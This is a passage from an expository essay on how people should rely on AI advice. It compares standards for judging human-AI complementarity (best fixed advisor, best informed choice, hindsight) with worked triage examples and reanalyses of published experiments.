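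*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same difference between following advice and telling good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75% of trials, but participants who saw only its overall advice followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in just 61.8%. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of input raised this to 66.9%. The increase came from participants following the AI more often, as they got no better at telling good advice from bad. Following it every time would have scored 75%.

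### The professor with a broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a good formula. The formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction, however good the formula's record, because that record comes from evenings when the professor could walk.

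The override is justified because the person knows a fact that the formula leaves out, and that fact changes the probability enough to reverse the prediction. The nurse who overrules his model because a patient's lips are turning blue is in the same position. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which classifies the reasons clinicians override AI recommendations, gives the example of a patient who reports not taking a medication, a fact missing from the chart. It separates such overrides from those in which the clinician has the same information as the system but judges it differently. Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the type has to be inferred from patterns in their decisions.

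The standard reply is that people think they have found a broken-leg exception more often than they have. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an article by MIT Sloan, accepts that a bank employee could override a loan approval after noticing that the applicant had a past arrest for fraud. But he says such cases are rare and people given the power to override algorithms use it too often because of biased impressions, so he would make the algorithm's decision final.

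Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found strong support for this reply among bail judges in a large American city, who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The researchers compared the rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among each judge's defendants with the rate they estimated the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share, so that they would not mistake a lenient judge for a bad predictor. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

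The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the less skilled judges, and for defendants with similar files, so counting overrides would not have identified them. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they placed more importance on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges placed more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. They may have mistaken that offence for a broken leg, though it was almost no evidence about the defendant in front of them.

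People may not rely on a tool more appropriately just because it improves. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that people used a diagnostic aid less efficiently as it became more useful. A rule for overriding a model should therefore require the person to have a fact the model lacks, and should also take into account how often facts of that kind have made the person right and the model wrong.

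### Whose expectation counts

Fok and Weld's definition depends on whether the AI is "expected" to do better, but it leaves open whose expectation counts. They warn that results may get worse if people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's, which suggests they mean the person's own estimate. On that reading, a nurse who wrongly believes he is better than the model for every patient relies appropriately when he rejects all its advice, even though the hospital needs to correct his mistake.

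Guo and colleagues instead use an ideal observer, a rational decision-maker who knows how the cases, the two predictions and the truth are statistically related, perceives all the information perfectly, and chooses whichever prediction has the better expected score. The overconfident nurse falls short of this standard. So does a careful nurse who was never told how accurate the model is, although it would be unfair to blame him.

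The choice of observer affects whether explanations matter. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer cannot change the ideal observer's decision, because she has already extracted everything useful from both. But a real person without time to solve a maze may benefit greatly from seeing a path drawn through it. Fok and Weld's inclusion of explanations therefore makes sense only for people with limited time or skill.

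A fair standard for judging the nurse is what a competent nurse would have expected, given the same training, the same patient and what the hospital had told him about the model. This standard lies between what he actually believed and what the ideal observer would have believed. The ideal observer is more useful for judging the hospital's whole arrangement, since a large gap between her results and the nurse's means that helpful information is not being used, whoever is at fault.

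### What outcomes can still show

Outcomes still matter under strategy grading because they are the main evidence for what to expect. A bad outcome can be a reason to choose differently next time, even though it doesn't make the earlier choice wrong.

How much an error should change later reliance depends on how surprising the error is. If the nurse already knows that the model is wrong in a third of disagreements, he learns little from one more error. An error by the 99.999% accurate AI is much more surprising. Suppose its user had allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault had reduced its accuracy to 90%. A working AI makes one error in 100,000 cases and a faulty one makes one in 10, so after a single error the odds are about ten to one that the AI is faulty. The user was right to follow it. Someone should now inspect the AI, but the user should still follow it next time, because 90% is better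 than the human's 60%.

An evaluator who has many outcomes can test the strategy itself. Angelova and colleagues did this by comparing judges' results across many defendants, without treating every arrest after release as proof that the judge had chosen badly. A hospital could likewise review all the patients for whom a nurse cited a fact the model didn't have, and check whether the nurse was right more often than the model.

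Sometimes the outcome never arrives, or arrives too late to be useful. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose examining the reasoning in such cases, and they treat over-reliance as a form of base rate neglect, the mistake of ignoring how common something is before considering new evidence. Let $p$ be the share of patients who are urgent, recall the share of urgent patients whom the model flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of non-urgent patients whom it flags. The probability that a flagged patient is urgent is then

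$$\Pr(\text{urgent} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{recall} \times p}{\text{recall} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)}.$$

If 10% of patients are urgent, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 20%, the probability that a flagged patient is urgent is 0.09/0.27, or one in three. The nurse may still be right to label a flagged patient urgent, because missing an urgent case is so harmful. But if he says he is 90% sure the patient is urgent because the model catches 90% of urgent patients, his supervisor can correct him that day, whatever happens to the patient.

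## Three standards for the best available prediction

The nurse gave the right label to 79 of the 100 patients. To judge that result, the hospital needs to know what he could have scored by choosing between his own labels and the model's. The answer depends on which of three standards it uses. The best fixed advisor is the score from always following whichever of the two is right more often. The best informed choice is the score from following, for each patient, whichever is more likely to be right given the information available before the outcome. The best choice in hindsight is the score from taking the right label whenever either of them gave it.

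### Definitions and order

Write $\ell_H$ and $\ell_{AI}$ for the losses of the human's and the AI's predictions on a case, $V$ for everything the person choosing knows about the case before the outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over cases. A bar followed by $V$ restricts the average to cases that look the same to that person. The losses under the three standards are

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \min\{\mathbb{E}[\ell_H],\ \mathbb{E}[\ell_{AI}]\},$$

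$$L_{\text{informed}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mathbb{E}[\ell_H \mid V],\ \mathbb{E}[\ell_{AI} \mid V]\}\big],$$

$$L_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\ell_H,\ \ell_{AI}\}\big].$$

The smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them, so the average of the smaller numbers never exceeds either average. Applying this to cases that look the same, and then to all cases together, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\ell_H, \ell_{AI}\} \mid V\big] \le \min\{\mathbb{E}[\ell_H \mid V],\ \mathbb{E}[\ell_{AI} \mid V]\},$$

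$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mathbb{E}[\ell_H \mid V],\ \mathbb{E}[\ell_{AI} \mid V]\}\big] \le \min\{\mathbb{E}[\ell_H],\ \mathbb{E}[\ell_{AI}]\}.$$

Averaging the first line over all cases gives $L_{\text{hindsight}} \le L_{\text{informed}} \le L_{\text{fixed}}$. Hindsight is therefore the hardest standard to meet, and the best fixed advisor is the easiest.

Guo and colleagues use the two easier standards, stated as scores instead of losses. Their rational baseline is the score of the best fixed advisor, and their rational benchmark is the score of the best informed choice, which their ideal observer would make. The difference between these scores, called the value of rational complementation, is the most anyone can gain by choosing between the two predictions case by case instead of always following the better advisor.

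### A question about paracetamol

Suppose the nurse asks each patient whether they have taken paracetamol, which can hide a fever. The model reads the patient's temperature but has no input for medication. Past records show how often each was right in the 30 disagreements:

| | Patients | Nurse right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken paracetamol | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Had not | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 20 |

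The nurse and the model agree on the right label for 60 other patients, so every standard includes those 60. Always following the model adds 20 correct labels, so the best fixed advisor scores 80%. The best informed choice is to keep the nurse's label for patients who have taken paracetamol and follow the model for the rest, which adds 8 + 16 = 24 correct labels and scores 84%. Choosing with hindsight would give the right label in all 30 disagreements and score 90%, because both the nurse and the model are wrong about the remaining 10 patients. The nurse's score of 79% is below all three standards.

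The accuracy of the best informed choice depends on what the chooser knows. When the nurse knew only how the model's mistakes divided between its two labels, it was 83%. Extra information can never lower it, because an ideal chooser can ignore what doesn't help. With no information about individual cases, it equals the accuracy of the best fixed advisor. If the chooser knew the outcome, it would equal the accuracy of choosing in hindsight.

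A cue can be informative about the model's accuracy and still not help the person choose, because it raises the standard only if it sometimes reverses the choice. Suppose the nurse had been right in 5 of the 12 disagreements over patients who had taken paracetamol and 5 of the 18 over patients who had not. The model would then be right in 58% of disagreements with paracetamol and 72% without. The nurse would have good reason to trust the model less in the first group, but it would still be right more often than he was in both, so he should follow it every time and the best informed choice would stay at 80%.

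These figures treat the past frequencies as exact. An analyst who kept splitting the 30 disagreements by finer cues would end up with one patient in each group and a calculated score of 90%. Any such rule therefore needs testing on new patients.

### The case for judging in hindsight

In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) defends the strictest standard, the best choice in hindsight, which he calls the pointwise-min oracle benchmark. He also accepts the best fixed advisor as a standard, but thinks the two measure different things. Comparing the nurse and the model's joint predictions with the best fixed advisor shows whether working together improves on using one of them for every patient, while the hindsight benchmark shows whether their final predictions improve on the best one available in each case.

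Ferrario considers the hindsight standard useful where errors in individual cases matter, such as in medical diagnosis, triage, and judicial and administrative decisions. He thinks the best fixed advisor may be enough in lower-stakes or large-scale work, where the real alternative is to deploy a single advisor and average performance matters most. He also applies the argument to ensembles of AI models, which may beat the best single model on average but fail to use the best available prediction on important cases.

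He measures the gain over each standard by subtracting the final predictions' average loss, $L_{\text{team}}$, from the standard's:

$$C = \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\} - L_{\text{team}}, \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{\ell_i^H, \ell_i^{AI}\} - L_{\text{team}}.$$

A positive $C$ means the team beats the best fixed advisor, and a positive $\Psi$ means the team beats the hindsight standard. The hindsight standard is harder to beat, so $\Psi$ is never larger than $C$.

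In his first illustration, $C = 2 - 1 = 1$ and $\Psi = 0 - 1 = -1$. Two predictions of the length of a hospital stay are enough to reproduce these totals. Both patients stay 6 days. The human predicts 6 days for the first patient and 10 for the second, the AI predicts 10 and 6, and the team settles on 7 both times. If the loss is the error in days, the figures are:

| | First patient | Second patient | Average |
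|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AI | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better of human and AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team's average error is half that of either advisor alone, but for each patient one advisor had made a perfect prediction, and the team replaced it with a worse one.

This example shows that a gain in the average can hide a missed opportunity in every case. The team may still have done well, because we don't know whether anyone could have told which prediction to take. If nobody could, the realistic alternative was a fixed advisor, who would have been 4 days out for one of the patients. A hospital that worries about single large errors might measure loss by the square of the error. The team's average loss would then be 1, compared with 8 for either fixed advisor, but $\Psi$ would still be $-1$.

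The hindsight standard is also an average, so it can hide bad individual results too. Suppose the human and the AI are each off by 3 days for all three patients, while the team is exactly right for two of them and off by 5 days for the third. Then $\Psi = 3 - 5/3$, or about 1.3, so the team beats the hindsight standard on average, even though its prediction for the third patient was worse than either advisor's. If individual errors matter, the hospital has to look at each patient's difference as well as the average.

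Ferrario also prefers the hindsight standard for a statistical reason, because it follows the usual practice of defining a quantity for each case and then averaging it over a sample. This is a weak reason to prefer it, since the best fixed advisor also has an ordinary sample version, as he notes.

### Perfect selection scores zero

In Ferrario's second illustration, the team picks the better prediction each time. With the same hospital stays, its losses are both 0, so $C = 2 - 0 = 2$ and $\Psi = 0 - 0 = 0$.

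He proves that selection can never do better than this. A team that selects always adopts one of the two predictions unchanged, so for every case $i$

$$\ell_i^{\text{team}} \in \{\ell_i^H, \ell_i^{AI}\}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \ell_i^{\text{team}} \ge \min\{\ell_i^H, \ell_i^{AI}\}.$$

Averaging over the cases gives $\Psi \le 0$. $\Psi$ is zero only if the team follows the better prediction, or one of two equally good ones, in every case. The proof works for any task and any loss. It also covers longer chains of advisors, such as an assistant, a specialist and two models, because repeated selection still returns one of the original predictions.

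Ferrario concludes that reliance can never achieve complementarity against the hindsight standard, however often the person relies appropriately. This follows almost directly from the definition. The hindsight standard is the score of a perfect selector, so even someone who always relies appropriately can only equal it. If the nurse chose correctly in all 30 disagreements, he would raise his accuracy from 79% to 90% and his $\Psi$ from $-0.11$ to zero, the highest value that selection can reach.

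The theorem implies that to do better than choosing between the human's and the AI's predictions with hindsight, a team must sometimes make a prediction that neither offered. Ferrario finds that combining predictions can do this for numerical estimates but runs into obstacles when the predictions are probabilities.

When a human and a model disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them is right, and choosing between them in hindsight already takes that label. The team can therefore do better than the hindsight choice only by overturning a wrong label that both gave. Clinicians sometimes do this. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven sets of clinical data, including one from 21 endoscopists who judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. In 10,580 judgements, the endoscopists corrected 245 errors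 that they and the AI had both made, but abandoned 173 correct answers that both had given. The net gain was 72 judgements, less than one percentage point.

### Two meanings of complementarity

Ferrario reserves the word complementarity for results that beat hindsight. The usual definition is older and easier to meet. Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in the *European Journal of Information Systems*, require only that the team's average loss be strictly smaller than the human's and strictly smaller than the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same condition, and Campagner and colleagues, in their paper on the seven clinical data sets, call it synergy. It amounts to beating the best fixed advisor, so the two definitions can disagree about the same results:

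| How the final labels come about | Accuracy | Against best fixed advisor | Against hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's actual choices | 79% | −1 point | −11 points |
| Following the paracetamol rule | 84% | +4 points | −6 points |
| Perfect selection | 90% | +10 points | 0 |

Under the older definition, the paracetamol rule and perfect selection both achieve complementarity. Under Ferrario's definition, neither does.

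The older definition suits a hospital deciding whether to keep both the nurse and the model. If the hospital would otherwise let the model label every patient, it needs to know whether involving the nurse improves on 80%, and the four extra correct labels from the paracetamol rule are a real improvement. Ferrario says that the older definition can "inflate complementarity", but it would not mislead a hospital asking this question. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses the definition in much this way. Its model predicts that complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them.

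Ferrario's definition suits a different question, whether the interaction produced anything that was not already among the predictions. A researcher who claims that discussion between a doctor and a model leads to new insights should have to show that the final diagnosis is better than whichever original diagnosis was better in hindsight. Choosing well between the two original diagnoses would not support the claim.

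Hemmer and colleagues keep the older definition but separate the two sources of improvement. In their example, an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and a human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that the AI also gets wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either gives it would remove 8 of the AI's 13 errors, and they call these 8 the inherent potential. The remaining 5 are the collaborative potential, because the team can remove them only by finding an answer that neither gave. In the nurse example, the model's 20 errors divide into 10 of each kind.

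They also measured both in an experiment on house prices. In one group, 48 participants estimated the listing prices of 15 houses, using a photograph of each house that the AI did not have, and then adjusted the AI's estimate. The AI alone was wrong by $163,080 on average and the team by $148,009, so the team achieved complementarity in the older sense. Choosing the closer of the participant's first estimate and the AI's for each house would have reduced the error to $101,110. In a second group of 53 participants who had no photographs, the team's error was $160,095, not significantly lower than the AI's.

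Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical data sets allow the same comparison for yes-or-no judgements. The first two columns of percentages in the table below come from their results, and the hindsight scores are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

| Task | Best fixed advisor | Final decisions | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% (AI) | 77% | 95% |
| Heart traces | 70% (AI) | 66% | 80% |
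| Spine X-rays | 79% (clinicians) | 88% | 95% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 83% (AI) | 78% | 93% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 81% (AI) | 80% | 90% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% (clinicians) | 84% | 95% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% (clinicians) | 80% | 87% |

The final decisions beat the best fixed advisor in three of the seven datasets and reached the hindsight standard in none. In all three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. Seven datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and five of them used a simulated AI. A much larger review also found complementarity in the older sense to be uncommon. In this 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), teams often beat humans alone but on average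 did not beat the better of human and AI.

Complementarity in the older sense differs from appropriate reliance. Campagner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no judgements where the person never changes an answer that the AI shares, the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone exactly when two conditions hold. The person must be right in more than half of the cases where they keep their own answer against the AI's, and the AI must be right in more than half of the cases where the person switches to its answer. The nurse was right in 15 of his 21 switches but in only 4 of the 9 cases where he kept his own label, so he fails the first condition.

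Another nurse with the same first labels accepts 13 of the 20 useful corrections and rejects 6 of the 10 pieces of bad advice. She chooses correctly more than half the time in both situations, which meets Campagner and colleagues' formal definition of appropriate reliance. She still gets 79 patients right (60 + 13 + 6), one fewer than the model alone, because she rejects 7 useful corrections and avoids only 6 of the model's errors.

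The ulcerative colitis data show the reverse. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 345 times and switched 174 times. They failed that test of appropriate reliance but still did better than either advisor, largely because they kept 494 correct answers when the AI was wrong.

### Two people tossing coins

The main objection to the hindsight standard is that nobody may be able to meet it. Imagine two advisors who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing separate coins. Each is right half the time, and both are wrong a quarter of the time:

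$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

At least one coin was right in 75% of cases, so choosing with hindsight scores 75%. Nothing known beforehand helps a person decide which coin to follow, so the best fixed advisor and the best informed choice both score 50%. A person who chose between the coins for years would score 25 points below the hindsight standard without making any avoidable mistakes.

Adding useless advisors makes the problem worse. Ferrario's version for several agents takes the best prediction from all of them, and with ten coin flips, at least one is right in 99.9% of cases. A hospital could therefore raise its hindsight score to almost 100% by adding coin flips, without any benefit to its patients.

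The nurse's own figures are open to the same doubt. He is right for 10 of the 20 patients the model gets wrong. A coin flip would also be right for about 10, so replacing him with one would leave the expected hindsight score at 90%. That score is therefore no evidence that the nurse has any information that the model lacks. The paracetamol table does provide such evidence, because the best informed choice scores 84% with the nurse and would score 80% with a coin flip.

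Numerical predictions have the same problem. Suppose two people make independent estimates whose errors follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. The closer of their two estimates has an average error of $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59, times the average error of either person. Choosing the closer estimate in hindsight therefore cuts the average error by 41%, even if nothing distinguishes it beforehand. In the house-price experiment, the same choice would have cut the AI's average error by 38%. The real errors were neither independent nor equally large, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a reduction of that size isn't evidence that participants could have recognised the closer estimate.

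Ferrario's argument therefore works better for evaluating a whole arrangement than for grading the person choosing. The fair comparison for the nurse is the best informed choice, based only on information a competent nurse could have had. If he follows the paracetamol rule and gets 84 patients right, he has used that information perfectly and is not at fault for missing the six additional correct labels in the hindsight score.

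### What the gap can still diagnose

The hindsight score is still useful as an upper limit. If the hospital needs to label 95% of patients correctly, no rule for choosing between this nurse and this model can achieve that, because both are wrong about the same 10% of patients. Better training in when to trust the model would not be enough. The hospital would have to improve one of the predictors, add another that is right where these two fail, or combine the nurse's and model's input to reach an answer that neither gave alone.

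If hindsight scores barely higher than the best fixed advisor, there is little point in studying how people choose. Suppose the nurse had been right for the same number of patients, but only for patients whom the model also got right. Both would then be right for 70 patients and wrong for 20, and only the model would be right for the other 10. Hindsight would score 80%, the same as always following the model. No cue or explanation could help anyone choose between them, since the nurse's label would never be better. Ferrario shows that the two standards coincide only when one advisor is at least as good as every other in every case, as the model is here.

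Comparing a gap with the best informed choice helps to show what to do about it. The nurse's gap is 10 points. Paracetamol accounts for 4 of them, and the hospital can recover those by giving him the rule. It cannot recover the other 6 with that information. The hospital could look for a second cue, but, as in the coin example, there may be none.

A low hindsight score can also mean that both advisors fail on the same cases. On the knee scans, the radiologist, the simulated AI, or both were right about 95% of the time, as expected if their errors were unrelated. For the colorectal lesions, the figure was 87%, compared with about 94% if the errors had been unrelated. The endoscopists and the AI tool were wrong together more often than chance would predict, perhaps because the same lesions were hard for both.

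*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain from working together, and that this correlation between human and model errors plays a significant role. On a range of real-world forecasting tasks, current models did not meet the conditions it derives for such a gain. Prompts designed to make a model's errors run opposite to people's had limited effect. Low correlation makes an improvement possible but doesn't ensure one. For example, the errors of two coin flips are unrelated, but combining the flips predicts no better than using one.

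Finally, a reviewer can use the hindsight standard to decide where to start. The nurse gave 21 patients the wrong label. For 10 of them, his first label and the model's were both wrong, so a review of how he chose between the two would find nothing. For the other 11, one of the two labels was correct, but he entered the wrong one. The reviewer can read those 11 files and check whether anything visible at the time should have led him to choose differently. If not, the error was bad luck and the reviewer can close the file.

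### Poor advisors and hidden losers

All three standards compare the final decisions with the available predictions, so none of them shows whether the decisions are good enough. If a nurse is right for 52% of patients, a model for 55% and the two together for 58%, they achieve complementarity in the older sense but still mislabel 42 of every 100 patients. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán point out that even unskilled people and highly inaccurate AI systems can achieve this kind of complementarity.

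Excellent results can still fail the complementarity test. If a model makes no errors, no team can have a smaller loss than the model, so a nurse who always follows it doesn't achieve complementarity even though every patient gets the right label. The test also ignores the size of the gain and the effort behind it. One extra correct label counts as complementarity whether the nurse spent a second or an hour checking. Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose treating past complementarity as evidence that a human-AI arrangement is reliable, rather than as the sole standard of success. They would weigh it alongside the arrangement's stability over time, its results for different groups and the effort it demands.

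Averages over several people can also suggest a benefit that no individual receives. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, one nurse 60% and a second nurse 90%. The weaker nurse starts following the model every time and rises to 80%, while the stronger one ignores it and stays at 90%. Their average rises from 75% to 85%, which beats both their original average and the model. But neither nurse beats whichever is more accurate, their own judgement or the model. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) calls this a selection effect rather than true synergy. Because its experiment could not identify the effect for any particular person, the paper derives a lower bound on the share of people who benefit.

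The same thing can happen to patients. Suppose that, of the 12 disagreements involving paracetamol, the four in which the model was right all concerned children. Keeping the nurse's label after paracetamol would still raise total accuracy from 80% to 84%, but all four children would get the wrong label. If the nurse also took age into account, he could follow the model for these children and his own judgement for the adults, and the best informed choice would rise to 88%. A hospital that looked only at the total would see four more correct labels and adopt the first rule, even though it mislabels these children.

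## Following the AI too often versus following it on the wrong cases

The nurse labelled 79% of patients correctly, five percentage points fewer than he would have with the paracetamol rule. He may have followed the model too often or for the wrong patients. Guo and colleagues measure the loss from each mistake separately, because people who make them need different help.

### Holding an ideal chooser to the nurse's rate

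The nurse switched to the model's label in 21 of the 30 disagreements, so his reliance rate is 70%. An ideal chooser who knew about paracetamol would follow the model only for the 18 patients who had not taken any, a rate of 60%. Guo and colleagues call the ideal chooser's rate the appropriate reliance level. People who follow the AI more often than this over-rely on it and people who follow it less often under-rely, so by this definition the nurse over-relies.

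Comparing the two rates doesn't show how much of his shortfall the difference between them explains. Guo and colleagues therefore imagine another rational chooser, who knows as much as the ideal one but has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. She ranks the disagreements by how much better she expects the AI's prediction to be than the human's, and follows the AI from the top of the list down until she reaches the required number.

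In the nurse's place, she has to follow the model 21 times. She starts with the 18 patients who had not taken paracetamol, for whom the model was right 16 times. She then has to follow it for three of the 12 who had, although for them it is right only a third of the time and the nurse two thirds. Her expected number of correct labels in the 30 disagreements is

$$16 + 3 \times \tfrac{4}{12} + 9 \times \tfrac{8}{12} = 23.$$

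With the 60 patients whom the nurse and the model both labelled correctly, she scores 83%, one point below the best informed choice.

Write $R$ for the score of the best informed choice, $R_\varnothing$ for the best fixed advisor, $R^m$ for the rational chooser held to the person's rate, and $B$ for the person's actual score. The two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}.$$

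The denominator is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case, which here is 84 − 80 = 4 points. The nurse's reliance loss is (84 − 83)/4 = 0.25 and his discrimination loss is (83 − 79)/4 = 1.0, for a total of 1.25. A total of 1 means a person does no better than the best fixed advisor, and a higher total means they do worse.

His main fault is therefore that he follows the model on the wrong patients. Suppose the records show that he followed it for 8 of the 12 patients who had taken paracetamol (67%) and 13 of the 18 who had not (72%). The rates are similar, so he asked patients about paracetamol but hardly used their answers when deciding whether to follow the model. Reminding him that paracetamol lowers a fever would address this better than a general warning to be more sceptical of the model.

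### Scoring zero without any skill

The same calculation for other ways of choosing shows how to read the two numbers:

| Way of choosing | Follows AI in disagreements | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol rule | 60% | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| The nurse | 70% | 79% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| At random, at the nurse's rate | 70% | 77% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Always the AI | 100% | 80% | 1.0 | 0 |
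| Never the AI | 0% | 70% | 3.5 | 0 |

Random switching at the nurse's rate would produce a larger loss than his own choices do. But someone who always follows the AI, or never does, has a discrimination loss of zero even if they can't tell good advice from bad. The rational chooser held to a rate of 0% or 100% has no choices to make either, so she can't do better. A low discrimination loss is therefore evidence of skill only if the person follows the AI in some cases but not others.

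Raees and Papangelis say that people who accept everything a more accurate system suggests are merely complying with it, even if their results improve. Guo and colleagues instead measure how much performance is lost through compliance. The loss is four points here because a useful cue exists, and would be zero without one.

### Why the losses are in payoff

The nurse's rate of following the model is ten percentage points above the ideal, but the number of correct labels he loses as a result depends on how much more accurate he is than the model on the patients concerned. Following the model for three extra patients lost him one correct label, because he was right for 8 of the 12 patients who had taken paracetamol. If he had been right for 11 of them, he would have lost two and a half. If he and the model had been right for six each, he would have lost none, and any rate from 60% to 100% would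 have done equally well.

Guo and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which neither the human's nor the AI's predictions carry any information about the truth. Every rate of following the AI, from 0% to 100%, then produces the same poor score, so criticising someone for being far from the ideal rate would be misleading.

Payoffs can also reflect how harmful a mistake is. If the hospital gives missed urgent patients more weight in the score, both losses change, and the appropriate level of reliance may change too.

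Using one scale also resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, researchers tend to conclude that the person under-relied. But when the same researchers sort the mistakes by outcome, most of the losses come from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. The nurse fits both descriptions, but both problems are minor when measured in payoff, because only one of his five lost points comes from how often he followed the model.

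### Estimating what an ideal chooser would score

The 84% was easy to calculate because the nurse had one cue with two values. Real cases come with much more information, and Guo and colleagues use their hypothetical re-arrest experiment to explain how to estimate the ideal for them. In the experiment, 200 participants each judge 20 defendants, producing 4,000 records. Each record contains the defendant's profile, the participant's first answer, the AI's prediction, the participant's final answer and what the defendant went on to do.

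Averaging over these records gives the performance of the best fixed advisor and the participants' actual performance. The performance of the best informed choice is harder to calculate because it requires the probability that each prediction is right given everything the chooser can see, and every profile may be different. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate for it.

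The upper estimate is based on the assumption that the records show exactly how well each prediction performs. For each combination of profile, human prediction and AI prediction, the calculation picks whichever prediction did better in the records. If a combination occurs only once, it picks the prediction that happened to be right that time, which is the best choice in hindsight. Having many people judge the same case doesn't always prevent this. A hotel review is either genuine or fake however many people read it, so if the profile identifies the review, the records already contain the answer.

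This changes how much of the loss is attributed to choosing the wrong cases. If each of the nurse's patients had a unique file, the upper estimate would be 90%. The rational chooser held to 21 switches would score 89%, because she would follow the model for the 20 patients it got right and one it got wrong. The attainable gain would appear to be ten points, the reliance loss 0.1 and the discrimination loss 1.0. Following the model too often would still account for one error, but following it on the wrong cases would account for ten instead of four. The extra six are patients whom nobody could have sorted correctly using paracetamol alone.

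For the lower estimate, Guo and colleagues group similar cases into clusters and pick one advisor for each cluster. An ideal chooser could use the same clusters, so she would score at least as high. With too many clusters, the choices would overfit the recorded outcomes again. To limit this, they choose advisors on one part of the data, test the choices on another, and weigh the extra score from finer clusters against the gap in scores between the two parts. They also repeat the calculations on random samples of the records to show how uncertain the estimates are.

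The rational chooser who must follow the AI as often as a given participant did needs the same two estimates. The calculation ranks each participant's 20 cases separately, so that one participant's quota for following the AI can't be used on another's cases.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published online experiments. Their main charts use the upper estimate, and an appendix repeats the analysis with clusters, so some of their conclusions are more secure than others.

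In 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the same kind of task that Schemmer and colleagues later used. Lai and Tan concluded that people decided better, and accepted the AI's predictions more often, when the AI gave them more information. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the five groups that saw the AI's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other four also saw either a heatmap of the influential words, a random heatmap, example reviews, or a statement of the AI's accuracy.

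But the AI alone did better than people in all five groups. It also did better than rational choosers who followed it as often as those people did, so participants rejected so many predictions that even choosing perfectly which ones to reject could not have made up for it. The best informed choice was only slightly better than the AI, which left very little to gain from human judgement. Because this is an upper estimate, the true gain could be even smaller. Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementarity. A small attainable gain also makes the two losses hard to interpret, since both are divided by it. If the gain were half a point, a shortfall of one point would give a total loss of 2.

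People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw the heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped them recognise the reviews on which the AI was more reliable than they were. But the accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it could help someone tell reviews apart only in combination with something else, such as how unsure they felt about each one.

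Bansal and colleagues (2021) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that it would not be dominant. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of the study in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation, with an explanation of its top choice, with explanations of its top two, or with one or two depending on the case. Every group was more accurate than both the AI alone and people working alone. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

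Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but this lowered their scores very little, because a rational chooser who followed the AI as often as they did scored almost as well as the ideal one. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases, and they captured only a small part of the attainable gain. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people see where the AI tends to succeed or fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

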